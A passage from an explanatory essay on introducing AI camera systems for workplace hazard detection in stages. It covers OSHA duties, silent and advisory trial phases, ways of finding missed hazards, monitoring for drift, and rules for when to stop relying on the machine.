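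US law puts most of the duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. On construction sites, competent persons must make frequent and regular inspections. In mines, a competent person must examine the workplace every shift but does not have to meet a set hit rate. For earthmoving equipment with an obstructed rear view, OSHA requires either a reversing alarm that workers can hear above the noise or an employee who signals that it is safe to back up. A camera with a model is neither, so a site could not use one to replace both, even if it had passed a test.

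An employer who installs a hazard-spotting system therefore has to decide what miss rate is acceptable, and will have to defend the decision if someone is hurt.

### Introducing a machine in stages

Some hazards are too rare for any test before deployment. If a gas cylinder leaks once in five years on an average site, collecting 300 real leaks would take 1,500 site-years. Staged leaks can fill part of the gap, but they cover only situations that someone has thought of. The alternative is to introduce the machine gradually, so that staff learn about the machine's misses while other safeguards still protect people.

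At first, the machine can run silently alongside the existing checks, with nobody acting on its output, so its mistakes cannot hurt anyone. A site with 10,000 encounters a year would record 300 in about 11 days, but those would involve the same few workers in the same weather. The trial should last long enough to include winter light, night shifts and new crews.

The machine's misses are hard to find because its records contain only what it reported. Reviewers could check a random sample of scenes in which it reported no hazard, but if 2% of scenes contain a hazard and the machine misses 10% of those, they would find only about two misses in every 1,000 scenes. Two faster methods would be to use radio tags that record when a worker comes near a vehicle, and to have staff place a dummy behind a parked excavator at unannounced times.

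Next, the machine can advise people who carry on with their usual checks, to test whether they use the advice. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI and the first human reader together flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors found at the next screening round. After human arbitration, only 8% of those cancers were still marked for follow-up. The readers had overruled many of the AI's correct warnings, often after comparing the images with earlier ones. A safety manager could lose much of a machine's benefit in the same way by dismissing a correct warning because the scaffold looked fine last week.

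A site should consider removing a human check only after that, and only for the hazard types on which the machine has met its limit. It might stop sending someone to look for loose cables but keep the spotter behind the excavator for years. For rare hazards, the machine may never leave the advisory stage unless many sites pool their results. Five hundred sites could collect the 300 leaks in three years.

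Monitoring has to continue because the machine and the site both change. Injuries are too rare to give a useful warning. A site that averages one injury a year will have two or more in about a quarter of years by chance alone, so a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for a long time. In the earlier example with a 10% miss rate, the machine and the other safeguards would fail together about 100 times a year, mostly without hurting anyone. If the site recorded these near misses, it would detect a doubling within weeks.

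Software can also check for signs that the machine is performing worse. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a method that estimates how often a model is right on new data, then uses a non-inferiority test to compare that estimate with the model's performance on the original test data. The method could detect that a camera's pictures have become harder to interpret, for example because the lens is dirty. It is less likely to catch errors the model makes with high confidence, so a site would still need some hazards whose presence can be confirmed independently.

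Before the machine goes live, a site should decide what result would make it stop relying on the machine. Suppose the limit is a 1% miss rate, and the machine misses eight of the first 300 people who walk behind a vehicle. A machine that just met the limit would miss eight or more in only about one in 80 trials of this size. The site should go back to relying on the spotter while the developer finds out why, and any new version should start again in silent mode.
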